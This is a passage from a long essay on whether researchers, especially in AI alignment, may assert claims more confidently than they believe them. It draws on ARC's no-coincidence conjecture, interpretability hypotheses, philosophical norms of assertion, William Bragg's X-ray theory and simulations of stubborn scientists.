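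Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, moved the idea closer to real AI. Using a standard approximation, they showed that very wide random neural networks give nearly independent outputs exactly when the function applied at each neuron is nonlinear and averages zero over a normal distribution. They then proposed a version of the conjecture for such networks. They call it the "correct" analogue of the Center's conjecture but say they are agnostic about whether it is true, so readers can easily distinguish their fairly confident claim about how to state the conjecture from the conjecture itself.

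Their conjecture as printed seems to contain a slip. The property that is supposed to be rare is that none of 2ⁿ inputs makes all n outputs negative. Each output is negative half the time, so an input makes them all negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and on average one input in the whole set will do so. If the outputs are roughly independent, the chance that none does is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2ⁿ) ≈ e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37.

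The verifier would have to accept all of these networks, about 37 per cent of the total, while accepting no more than 1 per cent of the total, which is impossible. The conjecture is easy to repair. If the property concerns only the first half of the outputs, its probability falls to about e^(−2^(n/2)). Neyman had worried about this kind of accident, and a reader can find this one with a few lines of arithmetic because Dunbar and Aaronson wrote the conjecture out in full.

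The Alignment Research Center's computational no-coincidence conjecture is apparently still open. In mid-November 2026, none of the latest posts on the Center's blog announced a proof or refutation. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* showed in 2025 that, given an extra assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself.

The informal principle still guides the Alignment Research Center's work. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) says without qualification that behaviour nobody would predict heuristically must have some structural reason. But it also says that the Center doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding such structure, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

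Christiano is more explicit in *Returning to ARC* (2026), where he divides the programme into two bets. He thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but gives less than even odds that finding them for neural networks is practical. He puts the chance of achieving the Center's most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent. He also thinks that if the work is going to fail, the Center has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. This last prediction is more useful to a funder than the formal conjecture because the funder can check it. It also partly answers Feyerabend's complaint that supporters of a research programme can always ask for more time.

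### Three speculative claims about neural networks

Neyman's post says that the Center can't rely on convenient assumptions, such as the assumption that networks represent features linearly. That idea owes much of its influence in interpretability research to another labelled conjecture. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, made three "speculative claims" about neural networks:

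- Features are the fundamental units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
- The network's weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand.
- Universality: similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks.

A direction here is a weighted combination of neurons. For instance, a network that recognises images might have a direction that becomes active when the network is shown a curve.

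Olah and colleagues compared their list with three claims that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues saw value in stating a strong version of something one believes, even if it might turn out to be wrong too. This is close to the case for deliberate overclaiming, except that they told readers their claims might be wrong.

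"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" gives no probabilities for its claims and offers tests for only some of them. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when its weights change, so a wrong prediction would count against an account of that circuit. It is much less clear what would show that features are not the fundamental units of neural networks. The paper does report evidence that is awkward for that claim, such as a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

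*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, suggested that a network can store more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap slightly, provided few features are active at once. One of the paper's small models stored five features in two dimensions, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. If large networks do this too, single neurons will respond to a mix of features even though each direction represents only one. Researchers then trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a network's activity as a sum of a few directions from a long list. In 2023 Anthropic used one to extract thousands of mostly interpretable features from a layer of 512 neurons. In Lakatos's terms this was progressive, because the change made to protect the claim led to a successful new method.

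In 2024 Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in a post that the "strong feature hypothesis" could be wrong. In the weak version of the hypothesis, networks represent many concepts as directions, and there is a lot of evidence for this. In the strong version, roughly, a network's activity consists only of these directions, or features, so a complete list of them would explain it. Smith thought researchers were relying on the strong version without enough support.

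Two papers from the same year gave counterexamples. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use it to answer questions such as which day is two days after Saturday. A single direction can't represent this well, because it would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends. Engels and colleagues responded by redefining features so that they could have several dimensions, similar to how Lakatos's class improved its concept of a polyhedron. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found a more damaging case in small recurrent networks, which had learned to store symbols by the size of their activity rather than its direction. They explicitly presented this as a counterexample to the strong version, though the weak version allows for it.

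The 2025 results on sparse autoencoders are harder to interpret. Smith and other members of the DeepMind team tried to detect harmful requests. A simple probe for a single direction worked almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar kinds of request. Probes built from autoencoder features did worse, so the team gave autoencoder research a lower priority. The results count against autoencoders, but the simple probe's success is, if anything, evidence that harmfulness corresponds to a direction.

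Other results from 2025 bear more directly on the claim that features are "fundamental". Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data with different random starting points, and in one case only about 30 per cent of the features matched. Patrick Leask and colleagues found that a feature for Einstein could be split into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". If these features were the basic units of a network, they should not depend so much on how researchers look for them. A defender can still say that the autoencoders are at fault and that a better method would find the true units. *Zoom In* does not specify when to give up that defence.

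The evidence for the claims about circuits and universality is also mixed. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced circuits in a commercial language model, but their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues had earlier trained small networks on a group theory problem. They found that all the networks used circuits from the same family, but which of those circuits a given network learned was arbitrary. This supports a weaker kind of universality than Olah and colleagues proposed.

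In 2026 few people seem to expect a complete account of a large network soon. A reader of *Returning to ARC* complained that the field had largely given up on ambitious interpretability. The Center replied that its own approach and the traditional one were both extremely hard, and doubted that any interpretability method could yet handle AlgZoo, a set of very small trained networks.

### Do the labels survive?

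The *Zoom In* claims kept their label in at least some later work. Anthropic's 2024 paper on extracting millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet called the underlying ideas hypotheses and recommended its method to readers who believed them. But calling something a hypothesis in an introduction doesn't stop people from building on it as though it were settled, which was roughly Smith's complaint. The word "speculative" also gave later researchers no estimate to update. If Olah and colleagues had given the features claim a probability of 0.3, somebody could have asked in 2022 or 2025 whether it had gone up or down.

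Labels get lost quickly, sometimes within a single post. Christiano opens *My research methodology* by giving himself a 25 to 50 per cent chance, then later defends a figure of 50 per cent. Similarly, Demski worries that newcomers mistake a Breaker's objections for predictions. If each person who repeats a conjecture keeps the label four times out of five, only about a third of fifth-hand versions will still have it (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

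The risk that a conjecture will lose its label is a good reason not to rely on labels alone, but a poor argument for overclaiming. A conjecture that loses its label becomes the flat assertion an overclaimer would have published in the first place. Readers who doubt it can still go back to the original and find out what the author thought, which they can't do if the original was also a flat assertion. It helps to put the uncertainty where people can't easily leave it out, such as in the claim's name. The Center did this by calling its claim a "conjecture", and Dunbar and Aaronson kept the word.

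A label can also protect a claim from criticism. An author who has called an idea speculative can dismiss a counterexample because they never claimed the idea was true, and go on working as before. The best safeguard is for authors to say in advance what would change their plans, as Neyman did.

The other objection is that hedged ideas attract less work. This is hard to test, because nobody sees the ideas that failed to attract any, but these cases don't support it. Olah and colleagues' speculative claims helped to start a field. Aaronson, a prominent complexity theorist, worked on the no-coincidence conjecture while remaining agnostic about it. A researcher at the Center explained that the 99 per cent figure avoided claiming too much but kept the conjecture "spicy", since many theorists think it is false. The conjecture's content made it provocative, so its authors didn't have to exaggerate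 their confidence. The Center has also attracted outsiders with prizes, and Christiano used his 10 per cent estimate in a post written partly to recruit people.

However, all of these people were already well known, and readers may take a 10 per cent chance from Christiano more seriously than a 60 per cent chance from a stranger. An unknown researcher who gives honest odds could well be ignored, and has more reason to exaggerate than Olah or Christiano.

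## Does a claim made without belief mislead those who hear it?

An unknown researcher who exaggerates to get a hearing benefits when readers take the claim at face value. Whether this wrongs those readers depends on what authors owe them, which is the first point on which the four views disagree. *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors* (Dang and Bright, 2021) argues that scientists announcing results to one another owe much less than people do in ordinary conversation. If this is right, some deliberate overclaims may be proper.

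### Three families of norms

A norm of assertion is a rule about when someone may properly assert a claim, p. Dang and Bright sort the rules that philosophers have proposed into three families:

- Factive norms require p to be true. In Timothy Williamson's well-known version, you may assert p only if you know it.
- Justification norms require good grounds for p. Jennifer Lackey's version allows you to assert something you don't believe, as long as it is reasonable to believe it and you assert it for that reason.
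- Belief norms require you to believe p, or in some versions to believe it with good reason.

The imaginary researcher breaks nearly all of these rules by flatly asserting that goals and planning horizons determine whether a system seeks power, while giving this a one in five chance of being true. The researcher doesn't believe the claim, and so can't know it. If one in five is what the evidence supports, the claim isn't justified either. It still has a 20 per cent chance of being true, but the researcher would then be right only by luck.

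Dang and Bright think a published scientific conclusion need not satisfy any of the three. They imagine a scientist, Zahra, whose careful study points to a new hypothesis. She knows that the existing research is against it on balance, and she isn't convinced herself, but she advocates it in her abstract, her conclusion and her talks. Sceptical reviewers accept the paper because she followed the best practices of her field. Later work shows that the hypothesis is false. Dang and Bright think Zahra acted as a scientist should.

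### William Bragg's neutral pairs

Their real example is the physicist William Henry Bragg. In 1907, the leading theory held that X-rays and gamma rays were pulses in the aether, the supposed medium for light. Bragg proposed instead that they were particles, each made of a positive and a negative charge bound together. According to *Lawrence Bragg's Brainwave Drives Father-Son Collaboration*, this "neutral pair" hypothesis explained why the rays were so penetrating and why magnets do not deflect them.

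Bragg had found a real weakness in the wave theory. A wave weakens as it spreads, yet an X-ray can give a distant electron about as much energy as the electron that produced the ray had. Bragg compared this to dropping a plank into the sea from 100 feet and finding that the ripple, 1,000 miles away, made a plank fly 100 feet out of a ship (Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Sir William Bragg*).

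His public wording varied in confidence. In 1907 he granted that a stream of X-rays contained some pulses, but said that neutral pairs explained the rays' properties more easily and called the existence of such pairs "not improbable a priori". In a 1908 letter to *Nature* he claimed an "experimental proof" that gamma rays were material, and said this "almost surely" carried with it a corresponding proof for X-rays. When other physicists pressed him, he replied that he could admit that pulses existed without weakening his contention that the most important part of both kinds of ray was material.

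Bragg knew that the evidence as a whole was against him. Charles Barkla's scattering experiments of 1905 had supported the pulse theory. Barkla then found that X-rays striking a material could produce remarkably uniform secondary X-rays, which the historian Bruce Wheaton judged "virtually unanswerable" evidence against Bragg. Bragg had also suggested that the positive half of each pair was an alpha particle. Stuewer (1971), in *William H. Bragg's Corpuscular Theory of X-Rays and γ-Rays*, notes that in 1908 Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger showed that alpha particles carry two units of charge, so a single electron could not neutralise one. Bragg now had to defend an unknown positive particle as well as the pair. Stuewer also points out that Bragg failed to mention that the physicist Cooksey rejected Bragg's interpretation of the evidence and explained the evidence by the momentum of a pulse.

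In 1910 Bragg wrote privately to the German physicist Arnold Sommerfeld that he expected someone to reconcile the particle and wave theories one day. He said of the neutral pair, "I do not wish to press this unduly or be dogmatic about it." He thought it was the best model available, but that he had "no right to claim more". He still kept defending the particle theory in print.

In 1912, Max von Laue suggested that a crystal might diffract X-rays as a fine grating diffracts light. Walter Friedrich and Paul Knipping confirmed this by sending a beam through a crystal of copper sulphate. Bragg's neutral pairs could not explain the result. According to New World Encyclopedia's *William Henry Bragg*, he responded that the problem was now to find "one theory which possesses the capacity of both". He and his son Lawrence used the discovery to work out how atoms are arranged in crystals, and they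 shared the 1915 Nobel Prize for this work. Barkla won the 1917 prize for his work on X-rays. In 1922, Arthur Compton's scattering experiments vindicated Einstein's idea that light comes in quanta, and physicists now think that X-rays behave both as waves and as particles. Bragg was wrong about neutral pairs but right that the wave theory was incomplete.

Dang and Bright conclude that Bragg's claims were false and unjustified, that he didn't believe them, and that he did nothing wrong in publishing them. The weakest part of their argument is the evidence that he didn't believe the claims. His strongest statement dates from early 1908 and the letter from 1910, when the case against him had grown, so he may have become less confident in between. He could also have doubted the neutral pair while still believing that the rays were particles of some kind.

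Buckwalter (2022), in *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing*, even counts Bragg as evidence for a belief norm. He takes Bragg's remark about having no right to claim more as acknowledging that norm, and points out that Bragg often hedged in print. But a hedge can also overclaim, as Dethier (2022) observes in *Science, assertion, and the common ground*. "Almost surely" is itself a claim about probability, which Bragg was in no position to make if he doubted the theory. Dethier is tempted to say that Bragg should have hedged more carefully.

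The case also doesn't show that overclaiming helped. Dang and Bright credit Bragg's provocative writings with stimulating research by other physicists, including Barkla. But Bragg also gave those physicists experimental results they had to explain. Even if he had published in *Nature* what he told Sommerfeld, Barkla would still have had a rival theory to attack.

### Why Dang and Bright would relax the norms

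Their first general argument is that scientists have to divide up the work. Bragg used high-energy X-rays, which behave more like particles in experiments, while Barkla used lower-energy ones, which behave more like waves. The two theories contradicted each other, and neither turned out to be true. But their conflicting reports helped physicists discover that the way they produced X-rays affected the rays' energy. If five laboratories defend five incompatible theories, at least four are defending a false one. A norm against publishing false conclusions would therefore forbid most of the work the field needs.

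Dang and Bright also argue from past error. Many successful theories have turned out to be false, and many published findings in psychology and cancer research have failed to replicate. Scientists who know this should count it as part of their evidence. Suppose a study alone makes a hypothesis look 80 per cent probable, but only 30 per cent of hypotheses with this kind of support have held up. A researcher who knows the record should be much closer to 30 per cent, and so shouldn't believe her conclusion. A belief norm would stop her from asserting it, but would allow a colleague who had never heard of the record to assert it. Dang and Bright object that a good system can't require its members to be ignorant or arrogant.

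These arguments give researchers good reason to publish improbable hypotheses, but not to sound sure of them. Zahra could write that her data favour the hypothesis and that earlier studies count against it. Buckwalter similarly argues that a researcher who has some evidence that we live in a computer simulation, but doesn't believe it, can still publish the claim that the evidence suggests we do. Dang and Bright accept that such hedging could bring papers into line with the ordinary norms. They set it aside because they care less about wording than about which ideas other scientists take up, and they think readers who understand the norms can adjust without scientists writing differently. Their arguments therefore give little support to deliberate overclaiming unless readers do adjust.

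The norm they propose is also stricter than their title suggests. An author may put forward a claim if a person would be justified in believing it from just the data of a properly conducted study and the earlier literature that the field expects the author to consult. The claim can be probable on that evidence even when it is improbable given everything the author knows. Zahra meets the norm only if her field doesn't expect her to take account of too much of the literature against her claim.

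Our alignment researcher would probably not meet this norm. A hunch about goals and planning horizons is not a properly conducted study, and someone with only the hunch would not be justified in believing it. Many alignment claims would be hard to judge by this norm, because it depends on each field's standards for which methods and literature count, and researchers in a preparadigmatic field don't agree on those standards.

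### When outsiders are listening

Dang and Bright apply their relaxed norm only to "public avowals", their term for the papers, talks, posters and preprints that scientists address to other scientists. They hold testimony to the public or to policymakers, such as the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to a higher standard. They warn that confusing the two can lead to disastrous misunderstandings. A layperson who read only specialist journals, where rival papers contradict one another, might conclude that scientists often say false things and then distrust the advice scientists give to governments.

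Dethier objects that the two audiences now overlap, since anyone can find papers online. Dethier thinks the same norms apply to scientists and everyone else, but that what you may assert depends on the common ground, which is roughly what everyone in a conversation takes for granted. For example, Kim and Mira agree to assume Q for the sake of argument. Mira realises that Q implies P, and announces that P is true. She doesn't know P, but Kim isn't misled, because Kim knows what they are assuming. In the same way, scientists writing for experts often set aside contested earlier results so that readers can weigh the new evidence against those results for themselves. A conclusion that is too strong given all the evidence can be harmless among readers who know what the author has left out.

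A claim made without belief can do harm among readers who take it as sincere. Dethier imagines Edward, a climate scientist with a new method that suggests humans have contributed less to global warming than previously thought. Edward knows that, given thirty years of research, the method is more likely to be flawed than the result is to be right. He also knows that media outlets that deny climate change search journals for results like his. He publishes anyway, writing that the new evidence "strongly indicates" a smaller human contribution. His colleagues see a method that needs investigating, while the outlets use his paper to argue against action on climate change.

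Dethier thinks Edward acted wrongly, but that he would have done nothing wrong had he made the same claim at a closed conference, or in a world where climate science was not a political issue. His evidence and his words are the same in each version, so the fault must lie in ignoring who would read them. Dethier therefore wants authors to hedge explicitly when outsiders are likely to read their work, and suspects that scientists should hedge more in general. Dethier also thinks it quite possible that scientists are never entitled to assert what they don't believe, and that doing so is just a widespread kind of imprecision.

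Alignment researchers are often in Edward's position. They publish much of their theoretical work as forum posts that anyone can read. Some also address officials directly, like the researchers who warned governments about sandbagging. It is less clear how funders and officials read the more theoretical posts, but researchers have discussed how those posts affect newcomers.

### A big insight or the best available lead?

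In *Intuitions about solving hard problems*, Ngo (2022) proposed a test for alignment research. Someone who has made an important breakthrough should be able to explain the key insight so that listeners readily see it as the type of idea that would matter a great deal if true. Einstein's idea that time is relative passes this test. Ngo also wanted anyone proposing an alignment technique to say explicitly which part of it is meant to overcome the main difficulty.

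Adam Shimi replied that the test was too strict and would rule out the productive mistakes he had already defended. He added that some insights look compelling only in hindsight. When Galileo redefined rest and motion to fit a moving Earth, his contemporaries could reasonably have thought he was changing the rules.

Ngo accepted much of this and suggested that the problem might be communication. Readers struggle to distinguish an author who claims an insight that could plausibly solve the alignment problem from one who means "this direction is the best thing I've got". He would be pretty happy if his post only made people say that they had meant the second all along. He cared because so many people trying to enter the field read alignment research online, and they often idolize established researchers.

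Experienced readers lose time too. Ngo said it had taken him ages to work through some posts on myopia, roughly the idea of building AI systems that ignore the long-term effects of their actions. He said he would have known immediately why he disagreed if the posts had stated the insight they depended on. He quoted the disclaimer on one of his own series as an example of good practice. In it, he called the techniques in the series "speculative brainstorming" and said he wasn't confident in any of them. He wondered whether he should make the disclaimer even more prominent.

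Shimi agreed that authors should present their ideas as leads. He was suspicious of people who claimed to have found a path to alignment, though some of their productive mistakes excited him. He thought authors could go further than Ngo's disclaimer by explaining which intuitions each idea builds on and where the current formalism fails to capture them. This would help critics as well as newcomers, because they would know where to look for a counterexample.

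The exchange records only two researchers' impressions, and neither accused anyone of exaggerating on purpose. But they began on opposite sides of an argument about unfinished ideas, and both ended by asking for clearer labels. If readers already struggle to tell a lead from a breakthrough when authors are vague, they are unlikely to notice when an author deliberately presents a lead as a breakthrough.

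### Is endorsement deceptive?

Under Will Fleisher's theory of endorsement (committed advocacy without belief), researchers may assert theories they think are improbable. Critics object that such assertions are insincere, because people normally present themselves as believing what they assert. Plakias, who defends publishing without belief, grants that readers assume, probably correctly, that authors believe the views they defend in print.

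Fleisher replies in *A Defense of Endorsement* that sincerity means intending not to deceive or misrepresent yourself, which doesn't always require belief. For example, if you tell someone to go home while secretly wanting them to stay, you are insincere even if you believe they will go. When a philosopher answers a question that the listeners all know is controversial, they expect an argument and don't plan to take the answer on trust. They assume the speaker endorses the answer, so a speaker who does endorse it deceives nobody.

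This defence covers only some of what researchers assert. In *Endorsement and Assertion*, Fleisher imagines a biologist who makes three claims: that a certain result from fossil DNA would show that dogs were domesticated twice, that she ran the test and got that result, and that dogs were therefore domesticated twice. She can advocate the first and third claims without believing them, since her colleagues will dispute both. But they will treat the second as evidence, so it has to meet a much higher standard. Buckwalter would require her to believe the third claim too, arguing that beliefs respond to evidence, so claims that authors believe are somewhat more likely to be true.

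The evolutionary biologist Greger Larson is a real counterpart to Gerry. He and his colleagues wrote that genomics and archaeology "reveal" a dual origin for domestic dogs. When asked how confident he was, Larson said that if he was being bold he would call it "a 7 out of 10". He had overstated the case in print, though by less than someone who asserts a conjecture they give a one-in-five chance of being true, and people who followed the debate could find out what he thought.

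Fleisher's defence depends on listeners knowing the convention. If they take an advocate's assertion as ordinary testimony, they will be misled about what the speaker believes. Fleisher admits that this sometimes happens, especially when a text reaches unintended readers. He thinks philosophical debate is worth the occasional confusion, and would rather teach outsiders how journals and conferences work than have researchers give up flat assertion. He also confines endorsement to inquiry, and holds that researchers should go by their credences in betting, engineering and public policy advice.

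Alignment research meets this condition poorly. Ngo complained that readers can't tell which kind of claim an author is making. The field also has trouble separating inquiry from engineering and policy, because a theorist who says what capable agents must be like is also telling people which systems would be dangerous to build. Dethier doubts that scientists in any field can usually keep the roles of advocate and expert apart.

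Even readers who know the convention lose information. Suppose that ten posts make equally confident claims, and that two of the authors have a credence of 0.7 and the other eight a credence of 0.1. A reader who knows these proportions, but not which author is which, and who trusts the authors' judgement should give each claim a probability of

(2 × 0.7 + 8 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.22.

This reader rates two of the claims much too low and eight too high, even though nobody has deceived them. The authors could prevent these errors by stating how confident they are in each claim.

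Researchers who endorse a claim without believing it have little reason not to say so. If every reader already knows, saying so adds only a sentence, and if some don't, they need to be told. A claim stated without that disclosure may still attract more critics, but any extra attention it gets from people who don't understand the convention comes from misleading them.

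## Does stubborn commitment help a research community?

A researcher who defends a claim more firmly than she believes it may mislead some readers, but she might still help her field by keeping alive an idea that everyone else would have dropped too soon. Philosophers have studied this with computer simulations, varying how stubborn the simulated scientists are while holding everything else fixed. On hard problems, moderately stubborn groups tend to find the truth more often, though they take longer. But these scientists are stubborn about what they believe and test, and they report their results honestly, so the simulations give little support to exaggeration.

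### A good method abandoned too soon

The philosopher Kevin Zollman published the best-known simulations in 2007 and 2010, adapting a model from economics. Each scientist has to choose between two methods with unknown success rates, much like a gambler choosing between two slot machines. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, describe how it works:

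1. Each scientist starts with a random opinion about the two methods.
2. She uses the one she thinks better a fixed number of times.
3. She sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to.
4. She updates her opinion by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

No researcher tests a method she thinks is worse. If the whole group comes to prefer the worse method, its members stop testing the better one and get no new data that could reveal the mistake.

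In the 2010 version, a scientist's opinion about a method is a beta distribution, Beta(α, β). The numbers α and β work like counts of past successes and failures, so her estimate of the success rate is α/(α + β). After s successes in n trials, her opinion becomes Beta(α + s, β + n − s).

Suppose everyone knows that method A succeeds half the time, but nobody knows that method B succeeds 51 per cent of the time. The first ten trials of B produce only four successes, though B will give four or fewer about 35 per cent of the time. A scientist who began with a Beta(1, 1) prior, which is almost no opinion, now estimates B's rate at 5/12, or 0.42, and abandons B. One who began with Beta(30, 20), as though she had seen 30 successes in 50 trials, estimates it at 34/60, or 0.57, and keeps testing it.

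Her stubbornness would be costly if B were worse than A. If B's true rate were 40 per cent, her estimate after n trials would be about

(30 + 0.4n)/(50 + n),

which does not fall to 0.5 until n = 50. She would need about 50 trials to give up on a method that deserved it.

She also stays partly because she started out optimistic. A colleague with a prior of Beta(25, 25) is just as slow to change her mind, but her estimate drops to 29/60, or 0.48, and she quits. In a closely related model, a small fixed share of extreme optimists is enough to keep the group from failing, while no amount of pessimism helps. So stubborn scientists save a good method only if some of them already favour it, and stubborn scientists who favour a bad method will keep it alive too.

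### Sparse communication and extreme priors

Sharing results can make premature abandonment more likely. If ten scientists with Beta(1, 1) priors each try B ten times and keep their results to themselves, the chance that all ten quit after the first round is about 0.35¹⁰, or 3 in 100,000. If they pool their results, they will all quit whenever the 100 trials produce fewer than 50 successes, which happens about 38 per cent of the time. The pooled data are more accurate than any one scientist's, but everyone acts on the same unlucky results. Complete isolation would also be a problem, because the scientists who quit would never hear from those who stayed.

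Zollman compared three ways of connecting a group of scientists. In a ring, each scientist sees the results of two neighbours. A wheel adds a central member connected to everyone, and in a complete network everyone sees everyone's results. He gave the two methods success rates of 0.5 and 0.499, let each scientist run 1,000 trials a round, and checked the groups after 10,000 rounds. The ring found the better method most often and the complete network least often. With ten scientists and a similar gap between the methods, switching from a complete network to a ring raises the chance of finding the better method from about 89 to 97 per cent.

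At first he drew α and β at random between 0 and 4, so a single round of results could easily change a scientist's mind. He then made the scientists more stubborn by raising the upper limit to several thousand, and the networks' order of reliability reversed. The complete network became the most reliable of the three, because stubborn scientists did not all abandon the better method after a bad run, and there was enough shared evidence to persuade the rest eventually. The ring did worse than before because too little evidence reached each scientist to overcome her prior, and many groups were still divided when the simulation ended.

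Limited communication and stubbornness therefore each helped alone but did harm together. Zollman concluded that a community needs "transient diversity", meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test the alternatives and then ends. In alignment, camps with different ideals may already pay little attention to one another's results. If so, making each camp more dogmatic could make a temporary disagreement permanent.

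### How hard the problem has to be

Rosenstock and colleagues reran Zollman's model with a wider range of settings, at least 10,000 times for each, and found that sparse communication helps only when the problem is hard. With ten scientists running 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than 2 percentage points when the better method succeeded 51 per cent of the time instead of 50.1, and vanished at 52.5 per cent. Larger groups also had less to gain. With 100 scientists and the better method at 50.1 per cent, the complete network succeeded in 99.12 per cent of runs and the ring in all of them, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network.

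The advantage grew when scientists ran fewer trials per round, because small samples mislead more often. But Rosenstock and colleagues thought such cases had better remedies than cutting communication. The field could keep sharing all its results and either have stubborn or exploratory scientists keep testing both methods or set a standard for how much data it needs before dropping one.

Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, list seven things that can keep disagreement going in such models, including stubbornness, confirmation bias and distrust between groups. They reject several as impractical or unethical. They recommend three, one of which is having funding bodies coordinate which topics people work on. This makes the case for stubbornness weaker than the simulations alone suggest, because a funder can keep people working on an unpopular idea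 without anyone having to reason badly.

Some evidence comes from real people, but it concerns communication more than stubbornness. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) reviews several experiments in which groups searched for good solutions, and reports that limiting the information they shared sometimes improved their performance. Wu and O'Connor describe one such experiment, in which teams of six had to develop new technologies by building on earlier ones. Teams whose members saw every innovation failed to reach the most advanced technologies, while less connected teams were much more likely to reach them. But in another experiment, poorly connected groups were generally at a disadvantage.

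### Confirmation bias

Gabriel and O'Connor (2026), in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, study scientists who tend to reject surprising results. When a colleague reports a result, a scientist works out the probability λ that her current opinion gave it, and accepts it with probability

p = λᵗ,

where t measures the strength of her bias. At t = 0 she accepts everything. If λ is 0.1, she accepts the result 56 per cent of the time at t = 0.25, 32 per cent at t = 0.5 and 17 per cent at t = 0.75. She always accepts her own results.

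The two methods had success rates of 0.5 and 0.499. Each scientist ran 1,000 trials per round, and there were 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings. Groups of every size settled on the better method more often as the bias grew stronger, but biased groups took longer to settle. Every unbiased group had settled within 10,000 rounds, whereas at t = 0.75 a few per cent of groups were still undecided after 30,000.

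It is less clear that the bias itself helps. These scientists ignore most of what their colleagues tell them, so they may benefit largely because they communicate less, as scientists in Zollman's rings do. They often reject even the results they expect, because a batch of 1,000 trials has 1,001 possible outcomes and even the most likely one is improbable. A scientist who is certain that a method succeeds half the time gives exactly 500 successes a probability of only about 0.025, so at t = 0.5 she would accept that result just 16 per cent of the time. However, bias still helped in another version that Gabriel and O'Connor tried, in which scientists consider only which method a result favours and how much they already favour that method.

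Stronger bias did harm because it could make scientists impossible to persuade, not just hard to persuade. When scientists completely rejected any result below a fixed probability, groups could split into camps that no longer learned from each other, and fewer scientists ended up with true beliefs on average.

Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk found a similar benefit with agents that learn by reinforcement instead of Bayes' rule. In *Moderate confirmation bias enhances collective decision-making*, confirmation bias improved group learning on a two-option task. Slower learning also recurs in *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023), where simulated communities took longer to reach the truth when their members discounted evidence from neighbours.

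### The stomach-ulcer bacterium

Zollman's historical example was the bacterial theory of ulcers, which Marshall and Warren eventually vindicated. Šešelja and Straßer's *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease* summarises the usual account, in which researchers investigated acid and bacteria in parallel until a 1954 study by Eddy Palmer seemed to rule bacteria out. Palmer had examined 1,180 people, but his staining method was unsuitable for detecting the kind of bacterium responsible. Zollman argued that Palmer's study was too influential, and that the bacterial theory might have been accepted sooner if fewer people had read the study or more had been stubborn enough to doubt it.

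Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether Palmer had changed researchers' minds. They analysed 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the period just before his study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail, while 145 contained the word "acid" or a word formed from it. A paper can mention acid without blaming it for ulcers, so the acid count probably exaggerates support for the acid theory. But the low count for bacteria suggests that researchers had largely abandoned the bacterial theory before Palmer published. Papers in other languages could change this conclusion.

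Radomski and colleagues also show that many researchers thought ulcers had several causes, including stress and personality, so the choice was not simply between acid and bacteria. Surgeons were getting good results by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion, and early claims to have found the bacterium responsible had failed to replicate. Radomski and colleagues conclude that the case does not show misleading results spreading too fast through a well-connected community, and they doubt that historians will easily find one that does.

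This seems right about Palmer, but the case is still relevant to whether stubbornness helps. Šešelja and Straßer have argued that the bacterial theory was worth pursuing in the 1950s, so the field could have benefited from more committed defenders. It had already had at least one in Edward Rosenow, who was convinced early in the century that bacteria caused ulcers. But he thought they spread from infected teeth and tonsils, and he advised surgeons to remove the infected tissue. Other researchers could not reproduce his results, and his failure may have made the correct version of the theory look worse.

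John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, was another defender who was right but had little influence. He began giving ulcer patients antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success, but he could not get his results published and eventually had to pay a fine for continuing. In Zollman's terms, he was stubborn but poorly connected. Marshall was stubborn too. He drank a solution of the bacteria, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics, but the medical community was persuaded only after others had replicated his and Warren's studies.

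### Stubborn belief and overstated claims

Stubborn scientists help in Zollman's model because they keep testing B and everyone connected to them sees the results. Someone who overclaims need not test B. Suppose a scientist estimates B's success rate at 0.42 and announces that it is 0.57. If she acts on her real estimate, she will work on A and produce no data about B. Her announcement may persuade other people to test B for longer, but it would be just as persuasive if B were worse.

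She could instead say 0.42 and keep testing B. The group would then get all the data a stubborn believer would have produced, along with an accurate report of what she thinks. The same is true of a researcher who endorses B without believing it, as long as she runs the tests and reports them honestly.

In a few models, people share conclusions instead of data. Zollman's review describes one in which a bag contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns drawing three marbles in private and announcing which colour they think is more common. If the first three people say "red", a fourth who has drawn two blue marbles and one red should also say "red", because the first speaker must have drawn at least two reds, which already cancels the fourth person's evidence. Later speakers reason the same way, so the whole group can be wrong even when their combined draws point to the right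 answer.

In experiments, some people ignore the earlier announcements and go by their own marbles, which gives later participants new information. This kind of stubbornness is useful because it makes a person's public statement a better guide to her private evidence, whereas overclaiming does the opposite.

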